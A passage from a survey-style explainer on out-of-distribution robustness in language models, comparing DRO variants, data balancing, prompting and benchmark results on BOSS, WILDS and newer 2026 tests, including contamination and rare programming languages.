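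$$\max_g \big\{ L_g(\theta) - L_g(\theta_{\text{ref}}) \big\}.$$

Like Oren and colleagues' baseline, the subtraction keeps the method from concentrating on sources that are hard for every model. The average group weights from this run become the data mixture for a much larger model, which trains in the ordinary way.

Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to set the training mixture for one with 8 billion. On the Pile, which has 22 sources, the large model's average accuracy on a set of language tasks was 6.5 points higher than with the default mixture, and it matched the accuracy of the model trained on the default in 2.6 times fewer steps. Perplexity improved on every source, including those whose share DoReMi had reduced. These are large gains in efficiency, but the perplexity tests used the same sources as the training data. The language tasks weren't chosen to differ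 from the training mixture in a controlled way, so the results don't show how well the model would perform on a new source.

### Preferences that differ between people

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on people's choices between pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Like ordinary training, it minimises the average loss, so the preferences of a minority may have little influence.

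Ramesh and colleagues developed a group-robust version in 2024. The groups are sets of people with different preferences, such as respondents from different countries in an opinion survey, and the method gives more weight to groups with a high loss. It improved results for the worst-off groups and narrowed the differences between groups. The test used the same groups as training, so it measured uneven performance within the training mixture, not performance on a new population.

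Other versions of DPO don't use groups. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes an approach by Xu and colleagues in which the uncertainty set contains all preference distributions within a certain distance of the training data. The distance can be the Wasserstein distance or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Xu and colleagues reported better results than standard DPO when the preferences at test time differed from those in training. This is a change in how people judge the answers, which is closer to concept shift than to unfamiliar wording, so there is no particular reason to expect the method to tolerate typos.

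### Hard problems as a group

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model tries each problem several times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Standard methods sample all problems equally often, so much of the training goes to problems the model can already solve. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, group problems by difficulty, using a running record of how often the model solves each one in at least one of eight attempts. A problem changes groups as the model improves, but only after its rate has crossed the boundary by a set margin, so that chance results don't move it back and forth.

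One of their two methods gives more weight to bands with a high average loss. The other weights all bands equally but allows more attempts at some than others, without changing the overall average. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 14,000 problems. Compared with the standard method, the first method raised the share of benchmark problems solved within eight attempts by an average of 10.6%, and the second raised it by 10.1%. These are relative gains, so a score of 50% would rise to about 55%.

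The groups need no labelling because the model's own results define them, but they reflect only differences in difficulty among the training problems. The reported gains are on mathematical benchmarks, so they are evidence that the method makes better use of the training data, not that the model is robust to questions in another style or subject.

### Learning from several teachers

*Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), applies DRO to distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate larger or more specialised ones. A student model with 3 billion parameters learns from three teachers, which specialise in maths, code and following instructions. Each subject is a group. For each answer the student writes, the method measures how far the student's next-word probabilities differ from the relevant teacher's. It must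 also set how many prompts to use from each subject, or how heavily to count them.

Chen and colleagues first tried plain Group DRO and found it unstable. Each subject's loss was noisy because it came from few answers. The subject with the highest loss changed 52 times in 145 steps. On more than half of the steps without a spike, the gap between the two worst subjects was smaller than the typical noise. At one point, the loss for code jumped to about 30 times its usual level. The weight for code rose from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high until the end of training, although code soon stopped being the worst subject.

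The effect lasted because each update multiplies each group's previous weight. A single loss of size M therefore raises a group's weight by a factor of e^{ηM} relative to the others. The group loses that extra weight only if the other groups have higher losses for long enough to offset it.

Their revised method makes three changes. It limits how far a single measurement can depart from the recent median, and it responds less to differences that are small compared with the noise. It also changes the definition of the worst case. If ℓ_g is the current smoothed loss for subject g and ℓ_g* is the lowest value it has reached so far, the new loss is

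$$h_g = \log \frac{\ell_g}{\ell_g^*},$$

up to a fixed maximum. A subject that has always been difficult scores 0 as long as it is at its best level, while an easier subject that has got worse scores higher. This is another form of baseline, and here the comparison is with the student's own past performance.

The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks for each subject, averaged over three runs. Open-MOPD is an earlier method that adjusts the balance between subjects during training without using DRO.

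| Method | AIME24 (maths) | AIME25 (maths) | LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | IFEval (instructions) | IFBench (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mixture | 23.25 | 23.30 | 21.42 | 21.30 | 72.41 | 21.03 |
| Open-MOPD | 24.64 | 24.70 | 22.46 | 22.31 | 74.26 | 23.72 |
| Plain Group DRO | 23.85 | 24.69 | 23.37 | 22.07 | 73.97 | 23.42 |
| Revised DRO | 26.72 | 26.09 | 23.79 | 23.01 | 74.74 | 23.08 |

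The revised method came first on five of the six benchmarks, all except IFBench, the only one designed to be out-of-distribution. IFBench tests 58 kinds of instruction that did not appear in the training prompts. Both versions of DRO beat the fixed mixture there by about two points, but Open-MOPD, which does not guard against the worst case, scored higher than either. The revisions that helped on the other five benchmarks gave no advantage over plain Group DRO on these new kinds of instruction.

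## Do any of these methods beat ordinary training in side-by-side tests?

Most of the gains reported so far come from the papers that introduced the methods. Researchers who test their own method choose the distribution shift, the version of ordinary training to compare it with, and the settings for both. Even when made honestly, these choices can produce a gain that disappears in other tests. For instance, Nguyen and colleagues reported SAFT's results at the setting that did best on out-of-distribution data, and Clark and colleagues used the test set to choose the strength of a penalty.

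Whether a method beats ordinary training can depend on the shift used to test it. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) ran the same implementations of several methods on two benchmarks. All but one of the methods beat ordinary training on DomainNet, where a model trained on photographs has to recognise sketches, but most did not on the real-world shifts in WILDS.

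A weak baseline can also make a new method look better than it is. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) criticises the continued use of BERT-base, a 2018 model, when researchers can fine-tune much better ones on a single graphics card.

### How BOSS chose its datasets

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) built BOSS, the benchmark used in several of the tests in earlier sections, to make the comparison fairer, because earlier studies had mostly picked datasets for their popularity. BOSS has 20 datasets, with one training set and three OOD test sets for each of five tasks.

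| Task | Training set | OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews | DynaSent (sentences meant to fool models), SemEval (tweets), SST (film reviews) |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments | AdvCivil (comments altered by an attack), Implicit Hate (tweets), ToxiGen (machine-written statements) |
| Inference | MNLI | ANLI (pairs meant to fool models), ContractNLI (contracts), WANLI (machine-written pairs) |
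| Finding names | Few-NERD (Wikipedia) | CoNLL (news), E-NER (legal text), WNUT (social media) |
| Question answering | SQuAD (Wikipedia) | AdversarialQA (questions meant to fool models), NewsQA (news), SearchQA (quiz questions) |

Yuan and colleagues required the training set to be large and varied, so that a model could learn the task from it. They required the test sets to come from different sources and differ from one another in content. Among the test sets that met those conditions, they preferred those on which a trained model lost the most accuracy.

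For sentiment, they started with seven datasets. They ruled out two as training sets because these had no neutral label, and two more because they had fewer than 10,000 examples per label. Amazon then won over Yelp because its reviews cover 29 kinds of product. To compare datasets, they turned every text into a vector with SimCSE, a model that represents sentences by meaning, and averaged the vectors. The similarity of datasets A and B, with averages μ_A and μ_B, is

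$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B) = 100\cdot\frac{\mu_A^{\top}\mu_B}{\lVert\mu_A\rVert\,\lVert\mu_B\rVert}.$$

IMDb and SST scored 84.62, one of the highest values for any pair. Both contain film reviews, yet researchers had often trained on one and used the other as an OOD test. A model can do well on such a pair without being able to handle a new kind of text.

Yuan and colleagues then trained T5-large on the Amazon reviews. It scored 90.94% on new Amazon reviews, 92.69% on IMDb and 89.25% on Yelp, but only 75.16% on SST, 49.90% on SemEval and 47.38% on DynaSent. Testing on only the first three would have missed these large drops.

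The similarity score predicts these results poorly. DynaSent is more similar to Amazon than Yelp is (57.30 against 49.22), but the model's accuracy on DynaSent was 42 points lower. Averages of this kind mostly reflect topic, and DynaSent is hard because people wrote many of its sentences to mislead a model.

BOSS also overstates how much performance drops under an ordinary shift, because its test sets were chosen by the size of the drop. This matters less for comparing methods, since they would have little room to improve on a benchmark where ordinary training already did well.

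### Five methods on BOSS

Yuan and colleagues compared ordinary training with five methods. Among them, EDA adds copies of the training texts with words randomly replaced, inserted, swapped or deleted. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already gets right with confidence. Label smoothing sets the target probability of the right label slightly below 1. The ensemble method, from Clark and colleagues, trains the main model alongside one that captures a shortcut.

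The fifth method, FreeLB, slightly changes the vectors v(x) that represent the words of a text, in whatever direction raises the loss most, and trains on the result:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell_\theta\big(v(x)+\delta,\,y\big)\Big].$$

The perturbation δ can be no larger than ε. Changing vectors instead of words avoids having to find a real synonym, but the changed vectors may not correspond to any text a person could write.

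The table shows the average over the three OOD sets for each task. EDA and the ensemble did not apply to the last two.

| Training method | Sentiment | Toxicity | Inference | Finding names | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.5 | 63.4 | 45.5 | 54.2 | 50.8 |
| FreeLB | 57.5 | 64.6 | 46.9 | 55.1 | 51.9 |
| Focal loss | 57.7 | 62.6 | 46.4 | 52.3 | 50.2 |
| Label smoothing | 56.6 | 62.8 | 46.2 | 54.7 | 49.8 |
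| EDA | 56.7 | – | 42.4 | – | – |
| Ensemble | 53.4 | 57.8 | 23.6 | – | – |

No method beat ordinary training on every OOD set. FreeLB did best, but it beat ordinary training on only 9 of the 15 sets, and its average gain across all 15 was 0.9 points. It gained 6.1 points on AdvCivil, and without that set its average gain is about half a point. AdvCivil also produced much of the gain from rewriting and from SAFT.

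Gains this small are hard to trust because the paper's figures are not fully consistent. The paper reports scores for ordinary training on AdvCivil of 57.47% in this comparison and 50.67% in another, and that difference is larger than FreeLB's gain. It names T5-base as the model for most tasks, but the baseline scores match those of T5-large. The table omits EDA's toxicity scores because they are identical to ordinary training's on all four datasets, probably by mistake.

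The ensemble lost much more accuracy on MNLI in BOSS than in its original paper. Clark and colleagues used a shortcut model designed for word overlap, and their ensemble lost about one point. In BOSS, the ensemble lost almost 12 points on MNLI and reduced accuracy on Amazon reviews from 90.94% to 50.72%. It beat ordinary training only on SemEval. The second model may have captured useful features along with shortcuts, which would have discouraged the main model from learning those features.

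The choice of pretrained model can matter much more than any of these methods. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLUE-X*, fine-tuned 19 models on eight tasks and tested them on 15 OOD datasets. ELECTRA-large averaged 74.62 and BERT-large 65.80, although both have about 335 million parameters. Changing the fine-tuning procedure had less effect. On MNLI, training only the final layer did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both ID and OOD data, while training that layer first and then the whole model improved results slightly.

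### Group DRO and invariant risk minimisation on WILDS

BOSS tested neither DRO nor any method that adapts during use. WILDS did test a form of DRO. Koh and colleagues compared ordinary training with Group DRO, IRM and CORAL, which penalises differences between domains in the averages and covariances of the model's features. Three of the ten WILDS datasets consist of text or code.

| Dataset | Ordinary, ID | Ordinary, OOD | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
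|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Amazon | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

The OOD figures for CivilComments, which groups comments by demographic identity, are accuracies on the worst-performing group. For Amazon, they are accuracies for the reviewer at the 10th percentile among reviewers absent from the training data. The ID figures for both datasets are average accuracies. Py150 tests code completion on new repositories, and its figures cover only method and class names.

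Group DRO gained 14 points on CivilComments but lost accuracy on the other two datasets. This fits its guarantee, which covers only groups seen in training. Every group in the CivilComments test set also appears in training, while the other two datasets test on new reviewers and new repositories.

Much of the gain on CivilComments may not come from DRO. Koh and colleagues attribute the improvements from CORAL and IRM to their own implementations, which sample the smaller groups more often. In the later study that extended WILDS, ordinary training with balanced classes reached 66.6% on the same measure, 3.4 points behind Group DRO, and results vary by about two points between runs. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) also found ordinary training competitive with IRM on CivilComments, even with noisy labels.

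### Adapting with unlabelled text

Of these comparisons, the extended version of WILDS comes closest to testing adaptation during use. Each method could adapt using a large amount of unlabelled text before the test, but not while answering. For Amazon, this text included reviews by the people in the test set, and for CivilComments it was a further collection of online comments.

| Training method | CivilComments, worst group | Amazon, 10th percentile |
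|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.6 | 54.2 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 66.9 | 52.3 |
| Further pretraining on the unlabelled text | 65.7 | 53.9 |
| Ordinary, with true labels for the extra text | 69.4 | 56.4 |

None of the methods clearly improved on ordinary training. DANN and CORAL both scored 53.3% on Amazon. DANN trains features that a second network can't use to tell the training and test domains apart. Even correct labels for all the extra text added only two or three points (last row), so an unlabelled method had little to gain. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* suggests that further pretraining failed because BERT's original training text already resembled comments and reviews. Earlier studies had found that further pretraining helped with biomedical and scientific writing.

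These results don't show whether adaptation helps with a larger shift, such as the noisy questions Ye and colleagues used in their tests. Methods that adapt while answering have come closest to an outside check when one team ran another team's method as a baseline, as Zheng and colleagues did with TLM.

### Does balancing the data work as well?

Two larger comparisons examined training methods that use groups. The first, *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), covered 20 methods and 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, with more than 10,000 trained models. It distinguished four problems: a shortcut, a rare attribute, a rare label, and an attribute missing from the training data. Existing methods improved worst-group accuracy for only some of these problems. Raising worst-group accuracy could also lower other measures, such as worst-case precision, which is the lowest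 precision for any label. A label's precision is the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct.

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, tested 18 methods, including ordinary training, on a shift that arises when developers combine data from several sources. Suppose one hospital contributes notes mainly from patients who misuse drugs, and another mainly from patients who don't. A model can then predict drug misuse from signs of the hospital, such as a local abbreviation. This shortcut fails if the first hospital later starts sending notes from all its patients.

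Tan and colleagues measured the strength of the link between source Z and label Y by

$$\log\alpha = \log_{10}\frac{P(Y=1\mid Z=1)}{P(Y=1\mid Z=0)}.$$

The training data had log α = −0.6, a ratio of about one to four. Since both sources and both labels were equally common, about 20% of the texts from one source were positive, compared with about 80% from the other. The OOD test data had log α = +0.6, which reversed the two percentages. Each method got 16 random searches for good settings, then five runs with the best settings found. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the reversed data for some of the methods.

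| Training method | Drug misuse in clinical notes | Mortality from clinical notes | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83 | 37 | 51 | 57 |
| Group DRO | 84 | 36 | 50 | 57 |
| Just Train Twice | 87 | 38 | 49 | 58 |
| IRM | 85 | 40 | 51 | 59 |
| Last-layer retraining | 85 | 35 | 58 | 60 |
| Repeating examples of rare combinations | 87 | 47 | 58 | 64 |
| Discarding examples of common combinations | 87 | 47 | 61 | 65 |

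The two simplest methods, which balance the training data so that the source no longer predicts the label, did best. Discarding data worked as well as repeating it. LISA, which mixes pairs of examples and also tends to balance the data, came third with 62%. Resampling also helped consistently when Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with attributes such as race and genre in place of the source.

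This looks inconsistent with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that Group DRO did much better than equal sampling on MultiNLI. The choice of groups may explain some of the difference. Sagawa and colleagues defined each group by both the label and the misleading cue, so the rare cases had their own groups. If each group is just a source, it still contains the misleading mix of labels, so training for the worst source does not necessarily remove the shortcut.

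Balancing also requires examples of every combination of source and label. Tan and colleagues point out that this is hard with hundreds of sources or attributes, because the rarest one limits how much data is left.

### Choosing settings without test labels

Each method has settings to choose, but a developer facing an unknown shift has no labelled examples of it to guide the choice. On the WILDS benchmark, Koh and colleagues chose settings using a separate OOD validation set, drawn from domains that appear in neither training nor testing. The OOD results were at least as good as when they used in-distribution data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the opposite on images, possibly because their benchmark had fewer domains, which differed more from each other. Koh and colleagues' approach also requires labelled data from a second shift that resembles the one the model will face.

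Developers may also lack group labels for their validation data. In the 2023 comparison of 20 methods, Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst label was surprisingly effective. This requires ordinary labels but no information about groups.

Better model selection can't fix every method. Tan and colleagues tested ordinary training throughout each run, using the OOD labels to look for a good stopping point, but OOD accuracy never came close to ID accuracy. The model had relied on the source from early in training, so there was no better version to choose.

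### Does better ID accuracy mean better OOD accuracy?

If OOD accuracy rose reliably with ID accuracy, a developer could improve the model on familiar data and expect a benefit elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues tested this by varying the size of the model, the length of training, the number of examples and the number of trainable parameters. They found three patterns:

- **A straight line:** OOD accuracy rises steadily with ID accuracy. This was the pattern for sentiment, finding names and most of the toxicity tests.
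- **A line with a bend:** OOD accuracy rises slowly at first, then much faster. Question answering followed this pattern, perhaps because models learn shortcuts before they learn the task.
- **A V shape:** OOD accuracy falls at first and then rises. This occurred mainly in inference, where Yuan and colleagues suspect that models of middling ability get better at detecting word overlap before they learn to look past it.

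The straight line relating ID and OOD accuracy has a slope below 1, so the gap between them widens as ID accuracy rises. With a slope of 0.6, for example, raising ID accuracy from 80% to 90% would raise OOD accuracy by only six points.

AdvCivil was the exception, as models with better accuracy on ordinary comments consistently did worse on it. Yuan and colleagues suggest that these models relied more on shortcuts, which the attack had removed. But a model that labels almost everything toxic also scores well on AdvCivil, so learning to recognise harmless comments could lower a model's score even if it doesn't rely more on shortcuts.

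The models in GLUE-X also mostly followed a straight line, except on one paraphrase task where the relation was inverse. But these comparisons were between models of very different ability. When Tan and colleagues repeated the same training with different random seeds, worst-group accuracy on training data did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy on OOD data. The strength of the shift was a much better predictor. Accuracy fell nearly linearly as log α moved away from its training value, and a linear fit explained between 86% and 97% of the variation. A developer who knows the shortcut can therefore measure the slope in advance and estimate how far accuracy will fall under a given shift.

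Accuracy may also drop because the new text is harder, not only because the distribution has shifted. To separate these effects, Koh and colleagues recommend training a second model partly on data from the test distribution and comparing the two models on the same test. Human performance is another reference point. In GLUE-X, the scores of human annotators who had seen only ID examples fell from 87.1 on ID data to 80.1 on OOD data, a drop of about 8%. The models' scores fell by 20% on average, and the best model's by 16%.

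### Tests that no longer trouble models

Some OOD tests have become too easy to show whether a method beats ordinary training. Gupta and colleagues collected the datasets used in 177 papers from 2020 to 2022, kept 101 pairs of training and test sets, and fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. For 14 of the OOD pairs, at least one model scored over 90% on ID data and lost no more than three points on OOD data. A small model was enough for most of these pairs.

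Other pairs remained hard, including almost all the pairs for checking claims and recognising paraphrases. Results were also mixed on challenge sets, which researchers design to expose a weakness. The best model scored 98.9% on the part of HANS with rearranged words, where BERT had failed badly, but only about 70% on the other two parts. The best score on the hardest round of ANLI was 49.6%.

Models with high accuracy can also make basic errors. Every model that Gupta and colleagues trained to recognise duplicate questions scored above 89% on the standard test. But when the researchers ran 53 simple checks of abilities such as handling negation and synonyms, no model scored above 95% on even half of the checks, and one averaged 51%. Larger models generally did better, but the improvement levelled off, and some scores fell by ten points or more from one size to the next.

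Tests with deliberate attacks have a different weakness. Gupta and colleagues found that published success rates exaggerate how well attacks such as TextFooler work, and that simple measures can stop these attacks. Stopping TextFooler is therefore little evidence that a defence would handle a stronger attack or natural shift.

### How far the results apply to models of 2026

Most of these comparisons used models with well under a billion parameters. WILDS used DistilBERT for comments and reviews, and BOSS used T5 and DeBERTa to test its five methods. The results are still relevant to small fine-tuned classifiers, which remain a cheap way to sort large numbers of comments or medical notes. For such classifiers, both the older WILDS results and the 2026 results of Tan and colleagues show that balancing the data is hard to beat when the groups are known, and that more complicated methods add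 little.

The accuracy figures don't carry over to much larger models that answer from a prompt, which BOSS tested separately. It is also unclear which of these datasets would be OOD for such a model. Yuan and colleagues note that public test sets may be part of its training text, so only text that people wrote after the training data ended is certain to be OOD. Yang and colleagues, whose tests of in-context rewriting gave mixed results, had to assume that their OOD sets were unfamiliar to the models.

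How much a method helps depends on the type of shift, and this pattern is more likely to hold at other model sizes because it comes from how the method works. Chen and colleagues' revised DRO, tested on a 3-billion-parameter model in 2026, also did not get the best results on new kinds of instruction.

Rankings may also be more stable than scores. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded the questions in standard benchmarks and found that large models' scores dropped significantly, while their order stayed fairly stable. However, the paper compared models rather than defences, so the order of the defences could still change on larger models.

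## Have larger models and broader training data made these defences unnecessary?

Most of the models in those comparisons learned a task from a single dataset. Widely used large models have trained on much of the public web, including slang, misspellings, contracts and computer code. Kinds of text that are missing from a film-review classifier's training data may be common in theirs, so they may not need a dedicated defence.

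### How varied text can act as a defence

The simplest benefit of varied training data is that it covers more kinds of text. Tweets, for example, are not out-of-distribution for a model trained on millions of them. Varied data also trains a model to infer what kind of text it is reading, because the right prediction depends on the kind of text.

*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) takes this idea to an extreme. It trains a model only on synthetic sequences, each from a new, randomly generated language. The model can't memorise the languages, so it has to infer each one from the tokens so far. The best possible prediction is an average over all the languages ℓ that could have produced the text:

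$$p(y_t\mid y_{<t})=\sum_{\ell}p(\ell\mid y_{<t})\;p(y_t\mid y_{<t},\ell).$$

A model can adapt to new text without any change to its weights. Suppose there are only two languages, equally likely at first. In one, "b" follows "a" 90% of the time, and in the other, 50% of the time. The model should start by giving "b" a probability of 0.70 after "a". Once "b" has followed "a" three times out of three, the probability of the first language rises to 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125) ≈ 0.85, and the predicted probability of "b" rises to about 0.84.

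This works only within the range of the training data. A language with a starting weight of zero keeps that weight no matter how much of it the model processes.

### From BERT to prompted models

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) provided early evidence for pretraining as a defence in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They tested 13 models on seven datasets under changes of style, topic and vocabulary. On a sentence-similarity test, an LSTM's score fell by more than 35% under shift, while the score of RoBERTa, a BERT variant pretrained on more data, rose slightly. A BERT model trained for natural language inference on telephone conversations scored 81.4% on new telephone conversations and 82.3% on letters.

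Larger versions of BERT lost as much accuracy under shift as smaller ones, so model size does not explain these results. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute them more to larger and more diverse pretraining data. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because some of the weaker models used word vectors derived from about 840 billion tokens, while BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion.

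Some of the shifts were also mild. One test used IMDb and SST, the two sets of film reviews that Yuan and colleagues later found to be unusually similar. When Yuan and colleagues tested large models on BOSS in 2023, the shifts were harder. The table compares their small fine-tuned models with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that answered from a prompt containing examples from the ID dataset. The OOD columns are averages over three test sets. (The small model's toxicity average is lower than in the comparison of training methods because of the paper's inconsistent scores.)

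| Task | ID, small model | ID, text-davinci-003 | OOD, small model | OOD, text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 84.6 | 57.5 | 73.7 |
| Toxicity | 88.6 | 78.2 | 59.6 | 68.3 |
| Inference | 89.4 | 71.2 | 45.5 | 53.2 |
| Finding names | 79.9 | 48.6 | 54.2 | 48.5 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 82.3 | 50.8 | 60.6 |

The small models won every ID comparison, but the prompted model won on 9 of the 15 OOD sets. Its 16-point gain on sentiment was far larger than any gain the dedicated training methods achieved on BOSS. On specialist text, the prompted model scored 55.3% on inference from contracts, compared with 37.1% for the small model, but did slightly worse at finding names in legal documents.

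LLaMA-7B, given the same kind of prompt, beat the small models on only 3 of the 15 sets, so prompting a large model was not enough by itself. Making the fine-tuned model larger helped less than switching to text-davinci-003. A 3-billion-parameter T5 model fine-tuned on the same Amazon reviews averaged 58.7% on the OOD sentiment sets.

The prompted model's scores also fell less from ID to OOD data, but that comparison is misleading. It had not been fine-tuned on the Amazon reviews, so they were not in-distribution for it as they were for the small model. It may also have seen some of the OOD sets in training.

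### When nobody knows what the model has seen

The last possibility, called contamination, makes any claim about a large model's robustness hard to check. Removing exact copies of the test questions from the training text is not enough. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which altered copies of the questions raised scores almost as much as clean in-domain data. It also reports that larger models were more sensitive to contamination, so a benchmark could make scale look like a better defence than it is.

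Outsiders can look for signs of memorisation, such as a model assigning unusually high probability to the exact wording of a test question. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that these signs can be weak in modern models and that small changes in wording can alter the result.

A safer approach is to test models on text that people wrote after the training data ended. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measures how well models compress such text, which is equivalent to measuring how well they predict it. The test needs new text regularly, because the old text ends up in the training data of later models. It also covers only base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions.

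However, text can be new without being different. A news story from this morning is certainly absent from last year's training data, but it may resemble thousands of stories that were present. To test robustness, researchers also need some reason to think that the text is unlike what the model has seen, and they have found several ways to arrange this:

- **Alter something famous.** *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) starts from 25 well-known puzzles and changes their numbers or constraints so that the remembered answer is wrong.
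- **Use something rare.** Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, chose programming languages that hardly anyone uses. They counted 684,596 public code repositories tagged as Python, 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck and 11 tagged as Shakespeare.
- **Use an invented language.** *ConlangBench* (2026) tests models on constructed languages, though the better-known ones have published textbooks that a model may have seen.
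- **Control the training.** A researcher who trains a model from scratch knows exactly what it has seen, but the model is usually small and its training text artificial.

### Dialects and languages with little text

Language models still perform worse on some English dialects than on standard English. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) reviews several earlier benchmarks, including one with over 1,200 reasoning and coding questions in both standard English and African American English. Models were less reliable on the African American English versions. A separate study of five other English dialects found consistent drops in performance across 12 datasets.

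*DialectLLM* (2026) tested 17 models on recognising and producing dialects. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.70 out of 1 and Qwen3-8B about 0.33. The paper argues that a model can't reliably understand users if it can't tell which dialect they are speaking. This claim seems too strong, since a reader can follow a sentence of Nigerian English without being able to name the dialect.

Differences between languages are easier to connect to training data. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compared GPT-4o's performance in 14 African languages with the amount of text in each language in FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. GPT-4o generally performed better in languages with more text, with Zulu and Hausa in the middle and Wolof among the weakest. GPT-4o is an old model, but this pattern is what one would expect if training data coverage explains much of the difference between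 languages. Adding more English text would not obviously improve performance in Wolof.

### Familiar puzzles with a changed detail

The opposite problem arises when a question looks too familiar. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the answer only requires counting the days.

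Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. About nine in ten of their errors on the altered riddles came from answering as if there were a trick when there was none. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, scoring 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the originals.

Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This resembles the "horror" shortcut in film reviews, except that the misleading cue is the wording of a whole question, and more training data can strengthen it.

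The results mostly show the models' first responses, because extended reasoning was turned off and the models had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The problem also affected some models less than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% across both versions and usually recognised when a literal answer was enough. People may have scored high on the altered riddles partly because they generally prefer literal answers, which lowered their scores on the originals.

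*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) takes a more favourable view of how models generalise, based on tasks that resemble constructed languages. It also cites experiments in which researchers gave a model a vector for a new word without changing its other parameters, and the model could then describe the word's meaning.

### Turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one

Sharma and Chopra's programming tests, which used the same 80 problems in each language, produced an even larger drop. The best models solved all of the problems in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the rare languages. In the basic tests, the models had documentation and sometimes three solved examples, but they solved only the easiest problems. The examples raised scores by 0.8 points on average.

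The rare languages are also deliberately hard to use, so unfamiliarity can't account for the whole difference. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and a Whitespace program consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Even an expert would take longer to write a program in them than in Python.

A few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested six coding agents on four of the five languages. The agents could edit files, run programs and keep their work from one problem to the next. According to *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), an article about the study, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%.

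*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming* reports that the strongest agents often avoided writing in the unfamiliar language and instead wrote Python programs that generated the required code. This is a form of rewriting, like turning a slangy review into plain English for a classifier, but the agents chose the method themselves. They could also check the generated code by running it, which isn't possible when checking whether a paraphrase kept the original meaning.

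In the earlier tests, GPT-5.4 at the same setting had solved at most 11.2% of the problems in any one language, even with feedback from up to five attempts. A model's accuracy without tools can therefore greatly understate its accuracy with them. The low score for Kimi K2.5 shows that tools help only if the model can find a good way to use them.

### Does reinforcement learning generalise further than imitation?

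Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers, while reinforcement learning (RL) rewards the model's own good answers. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared how well each method transfers to new rules.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and two tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training but had to say "left" or "right" in the test. The table shows results under the new rules, with accuracy per step for navigation.

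| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found a simpler explanation for failures like these. They trained models on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. A Qwen model trained to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right" scored 98% with those words and 0% when the prompt asked for numbers or letters instead. When the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring still accepted only the old words, the model scored 93%. It could still solve the puzzle, but it ignored the instruction about which answer words to use because that instruction had never changed during training.

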